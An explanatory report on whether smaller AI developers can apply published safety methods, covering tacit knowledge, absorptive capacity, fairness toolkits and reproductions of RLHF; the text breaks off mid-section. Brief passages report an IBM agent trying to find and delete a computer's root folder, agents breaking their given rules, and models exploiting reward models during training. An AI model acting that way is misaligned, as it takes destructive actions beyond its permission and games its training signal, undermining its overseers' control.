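# Whether Smaller AI Developers Can Use Published Safety Methods Without Expert Staff

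## What are tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity, and why might they limit AI safety?

AI safety work aims to keep AI models from causing harm. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test whether it could help with a cyberattack, and attack it themselves to find its weak points before somebody else does. The leading labs, the few companies that train the most capable models and employ large specialist safety teams, publish many of their methods as papers and release some of the code. Other developers can then use the methods without paying to invent them, but how well they can do so depends on what the papers and code leave out and how much their readers already know. Scholars had named both problems by 1990. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that its holder has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise,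 take in and apply knowledge that outsiders produced.

Once a leading lab publishes a safety method, anyone can download the paper or code for almost nothing. But according to the argument that tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity limit AI safety, another developer benefits only if someone on its staff can choose a method that suits its model, get it to run, and tell from the results whether it worked. Developers without such staff would gain little from the publication, and little more if labs published twice as much.

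A good argument against this view is that code is exact. Unlike a recipe, a complete training script contains every setting its author used, including those the author never thought to mention. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane calls AI an unusual science because its researchers build machine-like things that onlookers can repurpose. On this account, the best description of a trained model is the model itself, and anyone who has it can copy, edit and run it. Shevlane worried that dangerous systems would spread too easily, but the same ease ought to help safety tools spread. Training a strong model is also hard engineering, so a team that has managed it can presumably run somebody else's safety script. If it does not, it more likely did not want to or lacked the resources.

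### The work and the developers

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a separate scoring model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the main model towards answers that score well. Too much safety training can cause over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, because it contains the word "kill".

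A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as aid a cyberattack. Testers give the model tasks, tools and instructions, and count how often it succeeds. They try to draw out the model's best performance, because an attacker would too. This is called elicitation, and it takes considerable work. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

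In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately probe a system for harmful failures. A capability evaluation usually has a fixed set of tasks, while red-teamers make up their attacks as they go and often test the finished product with its safeguards on. Developers can then use the successful attacks in safety training.

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building a model safely rather than without safety measures, such as staff time, computing power, an earlier release, or answers to harmless requests that the model now refuses. Publishing a safety method spares other developers the work of inventing it, but the rest of the tax can vary widely with a team's experience. A practised team might get acceptable behaviour in two attempts, while a novice team using the same method might need ten and still end up with a model that irritates its customers.

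"Smaller developer" can mean a smaller lab or a downstream team. A smaller lab trains its own general models with far fewer staff than a leading lab. A downstream team adapts or builds on models that others trained, for instance by tuning a freely available model to answer a bank's customers. The argument that anyone able to train a strong model can run a safety script applies to smaller labs, but it is much weaker for downstream teams, which may never have trained a model from scratch. Downstream teams do, however, start with whatever safety training the original developer did.

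### Why written knowledge is incomplete

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a face. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but cannot say how they do it. A witness can convey a face with a police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can match each drawing against memory.

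Codified knowledge, the counterpart of tacit knowledge, is what papers, manuals, code and data can carry. The two are hard to separate in practice. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, notes that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions, and builds an economic model in which novices acquire it by working beside experts. Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. If so, no release of papers and code could ever be complete, but an incomplete release can still be useful. Engineers use manuals even though reading English takes tacit knowledge too. How useful a release is depends on how much of the necessary background the reader already has.

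Management scholars disagree about whether tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi thought that people can convert it through metaphors, concepts and models. Haridimos Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content waiting to be converted. The dispute matters for AI safety because leading labs could fix much of the problem by writing better documentation if Nonaka and Takeuchi are right, but would have to lend staff to smaller developers if Tsoukas is right.

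For this report, the most useful definition of tacit knowledge comes from Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*: whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or simply did not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Harry Collins is a sociologist who spent years watching physicists, including some who struggled to build a laser from published descriptions. This study followed attempts to repeat a measurement of Q, which indicates how slowly a crystal's ringing fades after it is struck. A team at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire had an unusually high Q, which made it attractive for gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Moscow figure, and until 1999 none got beyond roughly an eighth of it. Then a Moscow physicist spent a second week working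 in the Glasgow laboratory, and the group there measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West.

Collins gave five reasons why knowledge of this sort fails to travel on paper:

- Concealed knowledge: the holder keeps the tricks of the trade back, or the journal has no space for them. The Moscow physicist halved the pumping time on trial runs by accepting a poorer vacuum, a detail that researchers are unlikely to put in print.
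- Mismatched salience: in a new experiment any number of things might matter, and the two sides attend to different ones. The expert does not think to mention something and the newcomer does not know to ask. Moscow hung its crystals on very short threads. A published diagram even showed this, but readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing.
- Ostensive knowledge: pointing, showing or feeling works where words and pictures do not. The Moscow team had written that the thread needed grease, pork fat for example. There was no vocabulary for how much.
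- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something that matters without realising it, and a visitor picks up the habit without realising it either. Collins put part of the handling of threads and clamps under this heading.
- Uncognised knowledge: people do some things, such as speaking their own language grammatically, without knowing how. Collins thought none of this had to pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the language of physics.

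Parts of the list carry over to AI safety. A lab may conceal its best training data. Its staff may read hundreds of the model's answers by hand every week and never mention it because they see it as an obvious part of the job. But software closes some of the gaps that troubled the Glasgow physicists. A script passes on some unrecognised knowledge because it records settings that its author did not know were important. A lab can also publish ten thousand borderline requests with the right response to each, which comes close to showing someone in person, and nobody could do the same for grease on a thread. A script normally lacks the record of failed runs, the reasons for each choice, and the judgment of whether an output is good enough.

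Collins thought that tacit knowledge need not stay tacit. Contact between laboratories helps people notice details they had overlooked, and better science identifies factors nobody had recognised. Some skills spread until the whole community has them. Somebody may also package a procedure as a "turnkey" device that works without the skill. People who say that code is exact are in effect claiming that safety methods have already reached this turnkey stage. Some probably have, such as a ready-made filter that blocks certain words. A test for a capability that no model had a year earlier is less likely to have reached it.

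In a reply to Polanyi that Chuma and colleagues also discuss, Herbert Simon argued that a problem is well posed, and needs no tacit knowledge, once there is a test that recognises a solution and some way of generating candidates. A team with a trustworthy check can keep trying settings until one passes. The sapphire physicists were fairly lucky in this respect, because most mistakes lowered the reading and few could raise it, so a high reading could mostly be trusted. Mistakes also tend to lower the score in a capability evaluation. Success shows that the model has the capability, but the developer is usually hoping for a low score, which mistakes can also produce.

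Collins thought researchers could, with little effort, write down how hard a result was to get, but they mostly do not. He proposed that papers state how many attempts the first success took and how many a practised team still needs. The Glasgow group said the main thing they learned from their visitor was patience. They had been stopping after a morning, while he would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a disappointing reading. An AI developer who expects a published safety method to work the first time may well give up after a few tries and conclude that it never worked.

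### What the receiving organisation brings

Absorptive capacity concerns the recipients of knowledge rather than the experts who produce it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew on the psychology of learning, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who learned LISP as their first language.

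Firms get much of this prior knowledge by doing their own research, which produces new findings and also helps them understand other people's findings. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, called these the two faces of R&D. A firm therefore cannot just wait for its rivals' discoveries to reach it. One well-read employee is not enough either, because if a single "gatekeeper" follows the literature and explains it to everyone else, the others still need enough background to understand the explanation.

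They also wrote that outside knowledge is harder to take in when the material is complex, when its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind, when each finding builds on earlier ones, when the field moves fast, and when little of the knowledge is codified. Most of these conditions apply to AI safety. Speed is a particular problem for small teams because keeping up with a faster field takes more staff.

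The authors put the idea into a model. A firm's technical knowledge comes from its own research and from research done elsewhere, and its absorptive capacity determines how much of the latter it can use. As an equation:

knowledge gained = own research + γ × (spillovers from rivals + outside knowledge)

Spillovers are findings that rivals fail to keep private, and outside knowledge comes from places like universities and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, written γ (gamma), is the share of both that a firm takes in, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It rises with the firm's own research.

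In an invented example, two developers each do 2 units of their own research, and rivals and universities have published a combined 100 units. One developer has a γ of 0.05, and the other has a γ of 0.5.

| Absorptive capacity (γ) | Knowledge gained with 100 units public | With 200 units public | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 + 50 = 52 | 2 + 100 = 102 | 50 |

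Doubling the amount of published work helps the better-prepared developer ten times as much as the less-prepared one. The claim that more publication alone would do little for teams without experts rests on this difference.

In the model, a developer's absorptive capacity, γ, rises with its own research, but the same research effort yields less of it when the outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The two developers in the example do the same amount of research, so their very different values of γ must come from a difference in ease of learning. The same papers may be close to what one developer already does and remote from what the other does.

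To see γ move with research one needs an actual curve. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, uses a simple one in a related model. In slightly changed notation:

γ = (f + a × own research) ÷ (1 + a × own research)

Here f is the share of public knowledge that reaches a firm even if it does no research, and a is how much each unit of the firm's own research helps it absorb the rest. Suppose f is 0 and a is 0.1, with 100 units of public knowledge as before. A developer that increases its own research from 2 to 4 units raises γ from about 0.17 to 0.29 and its total knowledge from about 19 to 33 units, with most of the gain coming from better absorption. A developer that goes from 20 to 22 units of research gains only about 4 units of knowledge. On this curve, the first few experts add far more knowledge than the next few.

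Now suppose that f is 0.8, because the released files carry out most of the method for whoever runs them. The developer with 2 units of research ends up with about 85 and the one with 4 units with about 90, so the shortage of experts hardly matters. The dispute with those who say that code is exact is therefore about the size of f for each kind of safety work, which the model does not determine. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for the case in which outsiders need no special expertise, and they expected innovations fully built into equipment to spread faster than ones that demand skill from the user.

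A lack of capacity can also perpetuate itself. Cohen and Levinthal called the extreme case "lockout": a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again take in new knowledge from it, however valuable, because it has become a poor judge of which developments matter and catching up costs more the longer it waits. A firm also needs some absorptive capacity to see that it needs more. A developer with nobody who understands dangerous-capability tests may not notice that its own test was worthless. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel find that countries can fall further behind in the same way, since those that lag may be unable to use new knowledge. They also describe an opposing force, which is that countries far behind have more to copy and advance further each time they copy successfully.

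The evidence for this is indirect, and it concerns neither smaller labs nor downstream teams. Cohen and Levinthal studied 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using data on research spending from 1975 to 1977. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more of their sales on it where there is much to learn and learning is hard. The firms generally did. Research spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry, but a similar increase in the relevance of applied science, which is closer to firms' needs and so easier to absorb, had no such effect. This shows that firms behaved as though absorptive capacity matters, but the study did not measure whether they learned anything. Grünfeld disputes part of the conclusion because, in his model, a strong learning effect can lead competing firms to do less research, except where the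 market is small. His objection concerns how much firms choose to invest, and he accepts that research helps them learn.

The model omits several things that matter for safety. It uses a single γ for all outside knowledge, but a team may be able to run published code well and still be unable to interpret the output. It also adds knowledge up, so that absorbing 5 per cent of a method is worth 5 per cent of the whole. Many safety methods probably depend more on getting every step right. If a procedure has ten steps and a team gets each one right nine times out of ten, it gets the whole procedure right only about 35 per cent of the time.

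In the absorptive capacity model, outside knowledge also never does harm. At worst, a firm learns nothing and keeps what it had. But a developer who runs a published test badly, gets a low score and releases its AI system because of it is worse off than one who knows that nobody has tested the system. Firms in the model also build capacity because knowledge raises their profits. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who never buy the product, so a developer may have less reason to acquire the skill than the model implies.

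## Do people who did not invent a method manage to use it from published materials?

The absorptive capacity model does not show how much of a method a newcomer can learn from papers and code. Ideally, researchers would give the same published safety method to teams with different amounts of experience and compare the results, but the available evidence is less direct. The closest evidence is about free software that companies such as Microsoft and IBM publish to help other developers check whether an AI model treats groups of people fairly. Physics and surgery are less similar to AI, but success is easier to measure in those fields because researchers can check whether a laser fires or count how many of a hospital's patients die.

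### Lasers and crystals

Before the sapphire measurement, Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and is fairly cheap to make. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the design in 1970, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins visited them, traced who had talked to whom, and published the results in *The TEA Set* (1974).

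In Harry Collins's study of the TEA laser, no laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one, through visits, phone calls or staff who changed jobs. Advice from someone who knew the literature but had never built a working laser was not enough, and some groups failed even with good contacts.

Collins later described a detail that helps explain this. The wires between the laser's capacitors and its electrodes had to be short, but at first nobody realised it. People who copied the layout of a working laser got short wires by accident. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so a builder could follow it correctly and end up with a laser that did not fire.

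Secrecy was also part of the problem. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but withheld what the visitors did not think to ask about. More candid papers or open code would have solved much of this part of the problem.

The sapphire case followed the same pattern, and Glasgow succeeded only after the Moscow physicist's second week in its laboratory. In both cases the learners were professional physicists with suitable equipment, so general inexperience does not explain their trouble. But these were small studies without a comparison group, and the laboratories with good contacts may also have been the ones that tried hardest. Both studies also cover the early years of a technique. Companies later sold TEA lasers ready-made, and their customers did not need a personal contact in Canada to use them.

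### A safety procedure on one page

Laboratory apparatus may be a poor comparison for safety methods that consist entirely of words. The surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization published in 2008 is about as fully written down as a procedure can be. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks whether the patient has had antibiotics, and counts the instruments. Anyone can print the list for free.

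*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compares patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals were in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, and the study covered 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

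Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. Its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and nearly all of them adopted it. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, using more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Either change could have been due to chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90 per cent of operations.

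One explanation is that the eight hospitals received much more than the checklist itself. Local teams introduced it with lectures and direct guidance, and the researchers visited every site. In Ontario, staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that hospitals there had probably not really used the checklist.

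The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the year would count in the checklist's favour, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Teams carried out all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked in about a third of operations beforehand and a little over half afterwards, a real improvement but one that seems small for a near-halving of deaths. Ontario's death rate was already low, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The Ontario study also had weaknesses. Three months may have been too short for teams to learn a new habit, and its figures are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth.

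The two studies don't show which explanation is right. If Leape is right, a complete and free safety procedure changed little in Ontario even though the surgeons there were highly trained, so developers who hire experts could run into the same problem. But in that case, some local training and a visit made the difference at the eight hospitals, and those cost far less than a permanent team of specialists.

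### Toolkits for responsible AI

Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of their AI systems. Much of the published help for this work comes in toolkits, which are software packages of tests and corrections that developers can add to their own code. Fairness toolkits test whether a model's decisions differ between groups, such as men and women, and offer ways to reduce the difference. Interpretability toolkits estimate why a model gave a particular answer.

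*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies found that even people whose job included responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise or training. Some did not understand the mathematics behind common fairness measures. Others lacked a basic grasp of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a dataset.

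This number counts studies, so it does not give the proportion of practitioners who lack expertise. A study with a dozen participants counts as much as a survey of a thousand, and researchers who ask about difficulties will hear about them. The review also found more than 120 studies in which companies gave the work too little priority, so poor results do not necessarily come from poor skills. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal what goes wrong, but they are a poor way to measure how often it happens or how much a skilled colleague would have helped.

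In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a realistic task and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The participants had an average of three years' experience with machine learning and had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and had to build a model to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring. They then spent about half an hour exploring two free toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, and used one to check and improve their model.

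One participant, a data scientist at a very large financial services company, went through these steps:

1. Before opening either toolkit, the data scientist decided that sex was a sensitive attribute and dealt with it by removing or ignoring it.
2. The data scientist set the task up as a regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a grade.
3. On seeing that Fairlearn's worked example used a classifier, which sorts cases into categories, the data scientist abandoned the regression and switched to the same type of classifier, because this made the example easier to follow.

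Nine of the 11 participants thought sex was sensitive, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by leaving out sensitive attributes. Seven participants started with a regression, and five of them switched to classification once they saw that the toolkits supported it better. Most participants then copied code from the examples. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive attribute might imply.

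Leaving out sex often does not make a model fair, because other information in the data may be related to sex. None of the seven considered this. Leaving it out can even make things worse. If boys with middling marks go on to fail more often than girls with the same marks, a model with no information about sex will treat them alike and overlook some boys who need help. A team that deletes the column entirely also can't compare results for boys and girls.

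Switching to classification has less obvious drawbacks. With predicted grades, a teacher can rank the pupils and help as many as the budget allows. A yes-or-no answer needs a cut-off, and a pupil who misses it by one mark gets the same answer as one who misses it by ten. Classification might still be right for a particular school, but that choice should depend on the school's needs, and here it came from the example code.

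This is a problem for the idea that code is exact. The code ran, and participants could read every setting in it. In terms of the absorptive capacity model, newcomers probably learned much of how to run the software without any effort of their own, but much less of how to decide what to run. The example also did some harm, because it was so easy to copy that participants changed the problem to fit it.

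The review by Deng and colleagues cites the removal of sex from the data in a discussion of how people misuse tools, but participants had made that mistake before they opened the toolkits. The toolkits did not correct their misconception, though software can correct some misconceptions. The 2022 researchers suggested building in warnings about common mistakes, along with checklists and examples of how not to use the toolkits. A warning that appears when someone deletes a sensitive column would give users a little of the guidance an expert would provide.

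The study has limits as evidence about smaller developers. Eight of the 11 participants worked at organisations with at least 5,000 employees, and only two at companies with between 50 and 249. They were also using unfamiliar software under a time limit, though they said they would look for a quick solution at work too, as did 14 of the 24 people who answered a similar question in an accompanying survey. The researchers observed how people worked but did not compare the finished models with ones made by experts, so the study does not show how much unfairness the mistakes would have caused.

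#### Choosing among correct results

Even someone who sets a toolkit up properly has to know which result matters. Several studies in the review found practitioners who did not understand the difference between two common fairness measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often a model selects people from each group. Equal opportunity considers only the people who really qualify and compares how often the model finds them. An invented example for the tutoring task shows how they can disagree:

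| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Pupils who need tutoring | 20 | 40 |
| Pupils the model selects | 20 | 40 |
| Pupils who need tutoring and whom the model selects | 16 | 32 |
| Share of all pupils selected (disparate impact) | 20% | 40% |
| Share of pupils in need selected (equal opportunity) | 80% | 80% |

The first measure shows boys getting help twice as often as girls, while the second shows the model treating the groups equally. Both calculations are correct. The second measure seems better if the figures for need are reliable, because more boys need help. But if the figures come from teachers who tend to miss quiet girls who are struggling, the second measure would hide the bias, and only the first would show any sign of it. A developer has to know where the data came from to choose between the measures, and no toolkit can work that out.

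The fairness toolkit AIF360 alone offers more than 70 measures. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied how such toolkits affect the way developers handle harms. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, many practitioners in the study ran every available measure without understanding what the measures meant or whether they were appropriate, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Even a badly biased model will probably pass at least one measure if enough are run.

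The review also describes a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues that found a similar problem with interpretability tools. Data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. Without the charts, they might have stayed suspicious. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same overtrust, so the problem was not limited to the first versions of the tools.

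#### Adoption since 2023

According to the review, studies before 2022 repeatedly found that practitioners were unfamiliar with fairness and interpretability toolkits, and some had never heard of them. But studies since 2023 describe people using the toolkits in everyday work. Practitioners praised them for making it easier to get started, because they previously had to write everything themselves and had no central source of research-based help.

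Some practitioners also customise the output of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of estimating how much each input contributed to a model's answer, to show what matters to their own customers. This is better evidence of successful transfer than the number of users, because it is hard to adapt a tool sensibly without understanding something about it. Still, the review does not establish whether the newer users get better results, and the studies of misplaced trust suggest that some users still misread the tools.

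Practitioners have also learned to adapt written guidance to their own circumstances. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, points out that checklists and toolkits are often general-purpose, so they can lack the detail people need to use them. The paper studies how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist, and the review describes data scientists and product managers rewriting items and building them into existing routines. Earlier studies had found that such checklists rarely became part of daily work. The review also describes people learning responsible AI on the job from mentors, colleagues and professional communities. Collins would probably see this as personal contact teaching people what papers had not, though many of the mentors will have learned a good deal from published material themselves.

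It is unclear how far these findings apply to severe risks such as cyberattacks. Fairness may be unusually hard to build into a toolkit because people disagree about what it is. Whether a model can break into a computer system is a factual question, so better software could do more to answer it. But most of the studies in the review concern older AI systems that make predictions from data, such as which pupils will fail. These are simpler to test than chatbots, which can produce an enormous range of answers. The review also found growing evidence that generative AI, which produces text or images, has widened the gaps in knowledge and training. The toolkit studies could therefore overstate the difficulty of some safety work and understate that of the rest.

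### Teams that build on other people's models

Most toolkit studies concern people who train small models for a single purpose. Evidence about downstream developers is more directly relevant to AI safety. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 downstream developers and surveyed 86 more about harmful or biased output, leaks of private data, unreliable answers and misuse. Seven of the interviewees worked at large organisations, three at medium-sized ones and five at small ones, and one was an open-source developer.

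The developers were aware of the risks, but their work varied greatly in quality. Some tested a model by trying a few questions and reading the answers. One combined automatic scoring with human review of the answers that scored badly. Few did much before choosing a model. Only five interviewees mentioned reading about a model's weaknesses, and three mentioned examining the data behind it. Half said they relied on the companies supplying their models and services to have dealt with such problems. One said that people who use models from Meta don't need to think much about the ethical side.

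Larger organisations did not always do better work. One developer at a large organisation described testing with randomly chosen questions. A developer at a small one, building speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents and trained the model on them. This made the product fairer, because it would otherwise have worked worse for those children. Sixteen interviews are too few to estimate the effect of size, but they show that a small team can do careful work on a problem it knows well.

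One developer at a medium-sized organisation filtered a model's output with Llama Guard, a free model from Meta that recognises unsafe text. The filter took little skill to install, which makes it close to a turnkey device in Collins's sense. Knowing what else to look for took more skill, and the developer admitted that he ended up dealing only with the problems he could see, not the ones he had not expected.

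In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents agreed that a knowledge gap made it harder to deal with AI failures. This is weaker evidence that developers lack skill than it seems, because most respondents agreed with every challenge listed, including 64 per cent for the least popular, the trade-off between safety and performance. Only three of the 16 interviewees had raised the knowledge gap themselves, and one of them gave the example of the product's users, who did not understand a technical term about privacy.

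Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest average score, at 4.26 out of 5, just ahead of the knowledge gap at 4.21. The documentation complaint concerns information that model developers could write down but have not, such as how they tested a model for failures. More complete publication would help with that, even if it did not ease the shortage of staff.

Gao and colleagues also reviewed 874 reported AI incidents. About half involved unreliable models, and 31 per cent involved people using a system irresponsibly or outside its intended purpose, or relying on it too much. The researchers argue that some of these failures were avoidable because relevant research and guidance already existed, and conclude that this work is not reaching developers. This is plausible, but the incidents are weak evidence for it. A report of a self-driving car running a red light does not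 show whether its engineers had read the research, and the people interviewed had not necessarily worked on any of the systems involved.

Researchers know less about organisations with few resources, partly because people at large technology companies and universities are easier to reach. In 17 interviews, people from organisations such as startups, non-technology companies and public bodies described many of the same technical and ethical difficulties as people at big companies. They also had few resources and no in-house research team to ask. Startups in particular struggle to find time for responsible AI, a problem that has more to do with money than skill. None of this research measured how well such organisations used a specific published method.

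Evidence about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as operating other software, suggests that large companies have these problems too. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents for their own products. One had seen the company's security staff flag an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files. Another complained that the rules given to an agent did not really constrain it, because it could break them.

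These developers worked for IBM, which publishes AIF360. The company also had an AI ethics board and software for governing its AI projects, although the researchers did not assess how well these covered agents. Yet the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked. The interviewees raised ten kinds of risk, and a published catalogue of AI risks did not fully cover three of them, including agents that break their rules and errors that build up over many steps.

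Good methods for these risks do not seem to have existed yet, so there was little to learn from papers. Developers often gave the agent less freedom, fewer permissions or simpler goals instead. A small team can do the same without specialist knowledge, but its product becomes less useful, so its alignment tax is higher than that of a team that knows how to make a more capable agent safe.

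## Can a smaller developer reproduce safety training from papers and code?

RLHF, the best-known safety training technique, is a good test case because researchers outside the leading labs have spent years rebuilding it in the open. A smaller lab can now run the algorithm with free software, which was much harder before 2024. Choosing the data and judging the result are still difficult, and leading labs have made mistakes at both. Most of the researchers who rebuilt RLHF worked at well-equipped organisations such as Hugging Face, which hosts free AI models and software, or the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Their work shows what experts outside the leading labs can do with papers and code, but it is weaker evidence of how novices would fare.

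### The three steps of RLHF

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt that system and listed 25 details that a developer has to get right in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024).

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a model that has only learned to continue text to imitate examples of good answers. For its summarization model, OpenAI used about 117,000 posts with summaries written by people. For safety training, the examples would include harmful requests with suitable refusals. A paper will usually give the number of examples, but it may not explain how the developer prepared them. For instance, when a post was too long, OpenAI's software removed the last paragraph instead of cutting the text off mid-sentence. Each example also needs a marker where the answer ends, and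 short examples need filler to reach a standard length. Many developers use the same symbol for both, so the software ignores the end marker along with the filler and the model never learns to stop writing.

Next, the developer trains the scoring model, called the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers. The gap between two scores stands for a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

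If a reward model scores response A one point above response B, people have about a 73 per cent chance of preferring A, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88 per cent. Papers often leave out how the people comparing responses were told to weigh helpfulness against harm, and how the developer decided when to stop training. They can also contain errors. Huang and colleagues read OpenAI's code and found a typing error in its paper's formula for the reward model's starting values, which supports the argument that code is exact.

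The last step, reinforcement learning, pushes the main model towards answers that score well. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that cares about nothing but the score will find strange answers that the reward model overrates. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀) ]

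- x is a prompt, and y is the answer the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the end of supervised fine-tuning.
- KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the model writes text that the copy would have been unlikely to write.
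- β (beta) is the price of each unit of divergence.

Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by half a point. If β is too low, the model can exploit the reward model, and if it is too high, the model learns very little. The right value depends partly on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores are twice as spread out, the same β has half the effect, so a developer can't safely copy the number from a paper for a different reward model.

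The usual algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the model can change in one update. One pitfall is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and makes the probabilities that PPO compares unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned it off. They also scored any answer without an end marker as −1, because the reward model had only learned to score finished answers.

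### Rebuilding RLHF in 2023 and 2024

Early attempts to copy RLHF often failed in a way that was hard to detect. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance trained models with standard PPO. The reward rose and the training looked stable, but people and GPT-4 judged the answers to be no better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model overrated.

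Three measures gave better warning of failure than the reward itself: divergence from the starting model, answer length, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model finds its own text. In failed runs, divergence rose sharply, answers got longer, and perplexity fell because the model was repeating a formula. Of the remedies tested, only penalising divergence or rewarding varied output kept training stable for long.

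The reward model also caused trouble. Its accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, so a developer might reasonably have stopped there to save money. But PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version, even though that version was about as accurate as the one trained for a full pass through the data. The finished reward models also made mistakes. One scored a confident recipe containing errors higher than an answer that asked the user for more information. A developer would have had to read examples to find this out.

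Huang and colleagues gave three reasons why the open-source community had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's results. Small implementation details can make training unstable, it is hard to judge whether a general assistant has improved, and each attempt takes a long time. They chose summaries partly to avoid the last two problems, because summaries are short and bad ones are fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI had released its data, a trained model and some code, but Huang's team still had to guess at some steps. For example, OpenAI had trained on a million prompts but the dataset held only about 117,000, so the team concluded that OpenAI must have reused prompts.

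The team trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), repeating each run from four random starting points. As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, and GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries, but the RLHF models still beat the models with only supervised fine-tuning when the team compared summaries of similar length.

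Their smallest models show how easily a developer can miss a failure:

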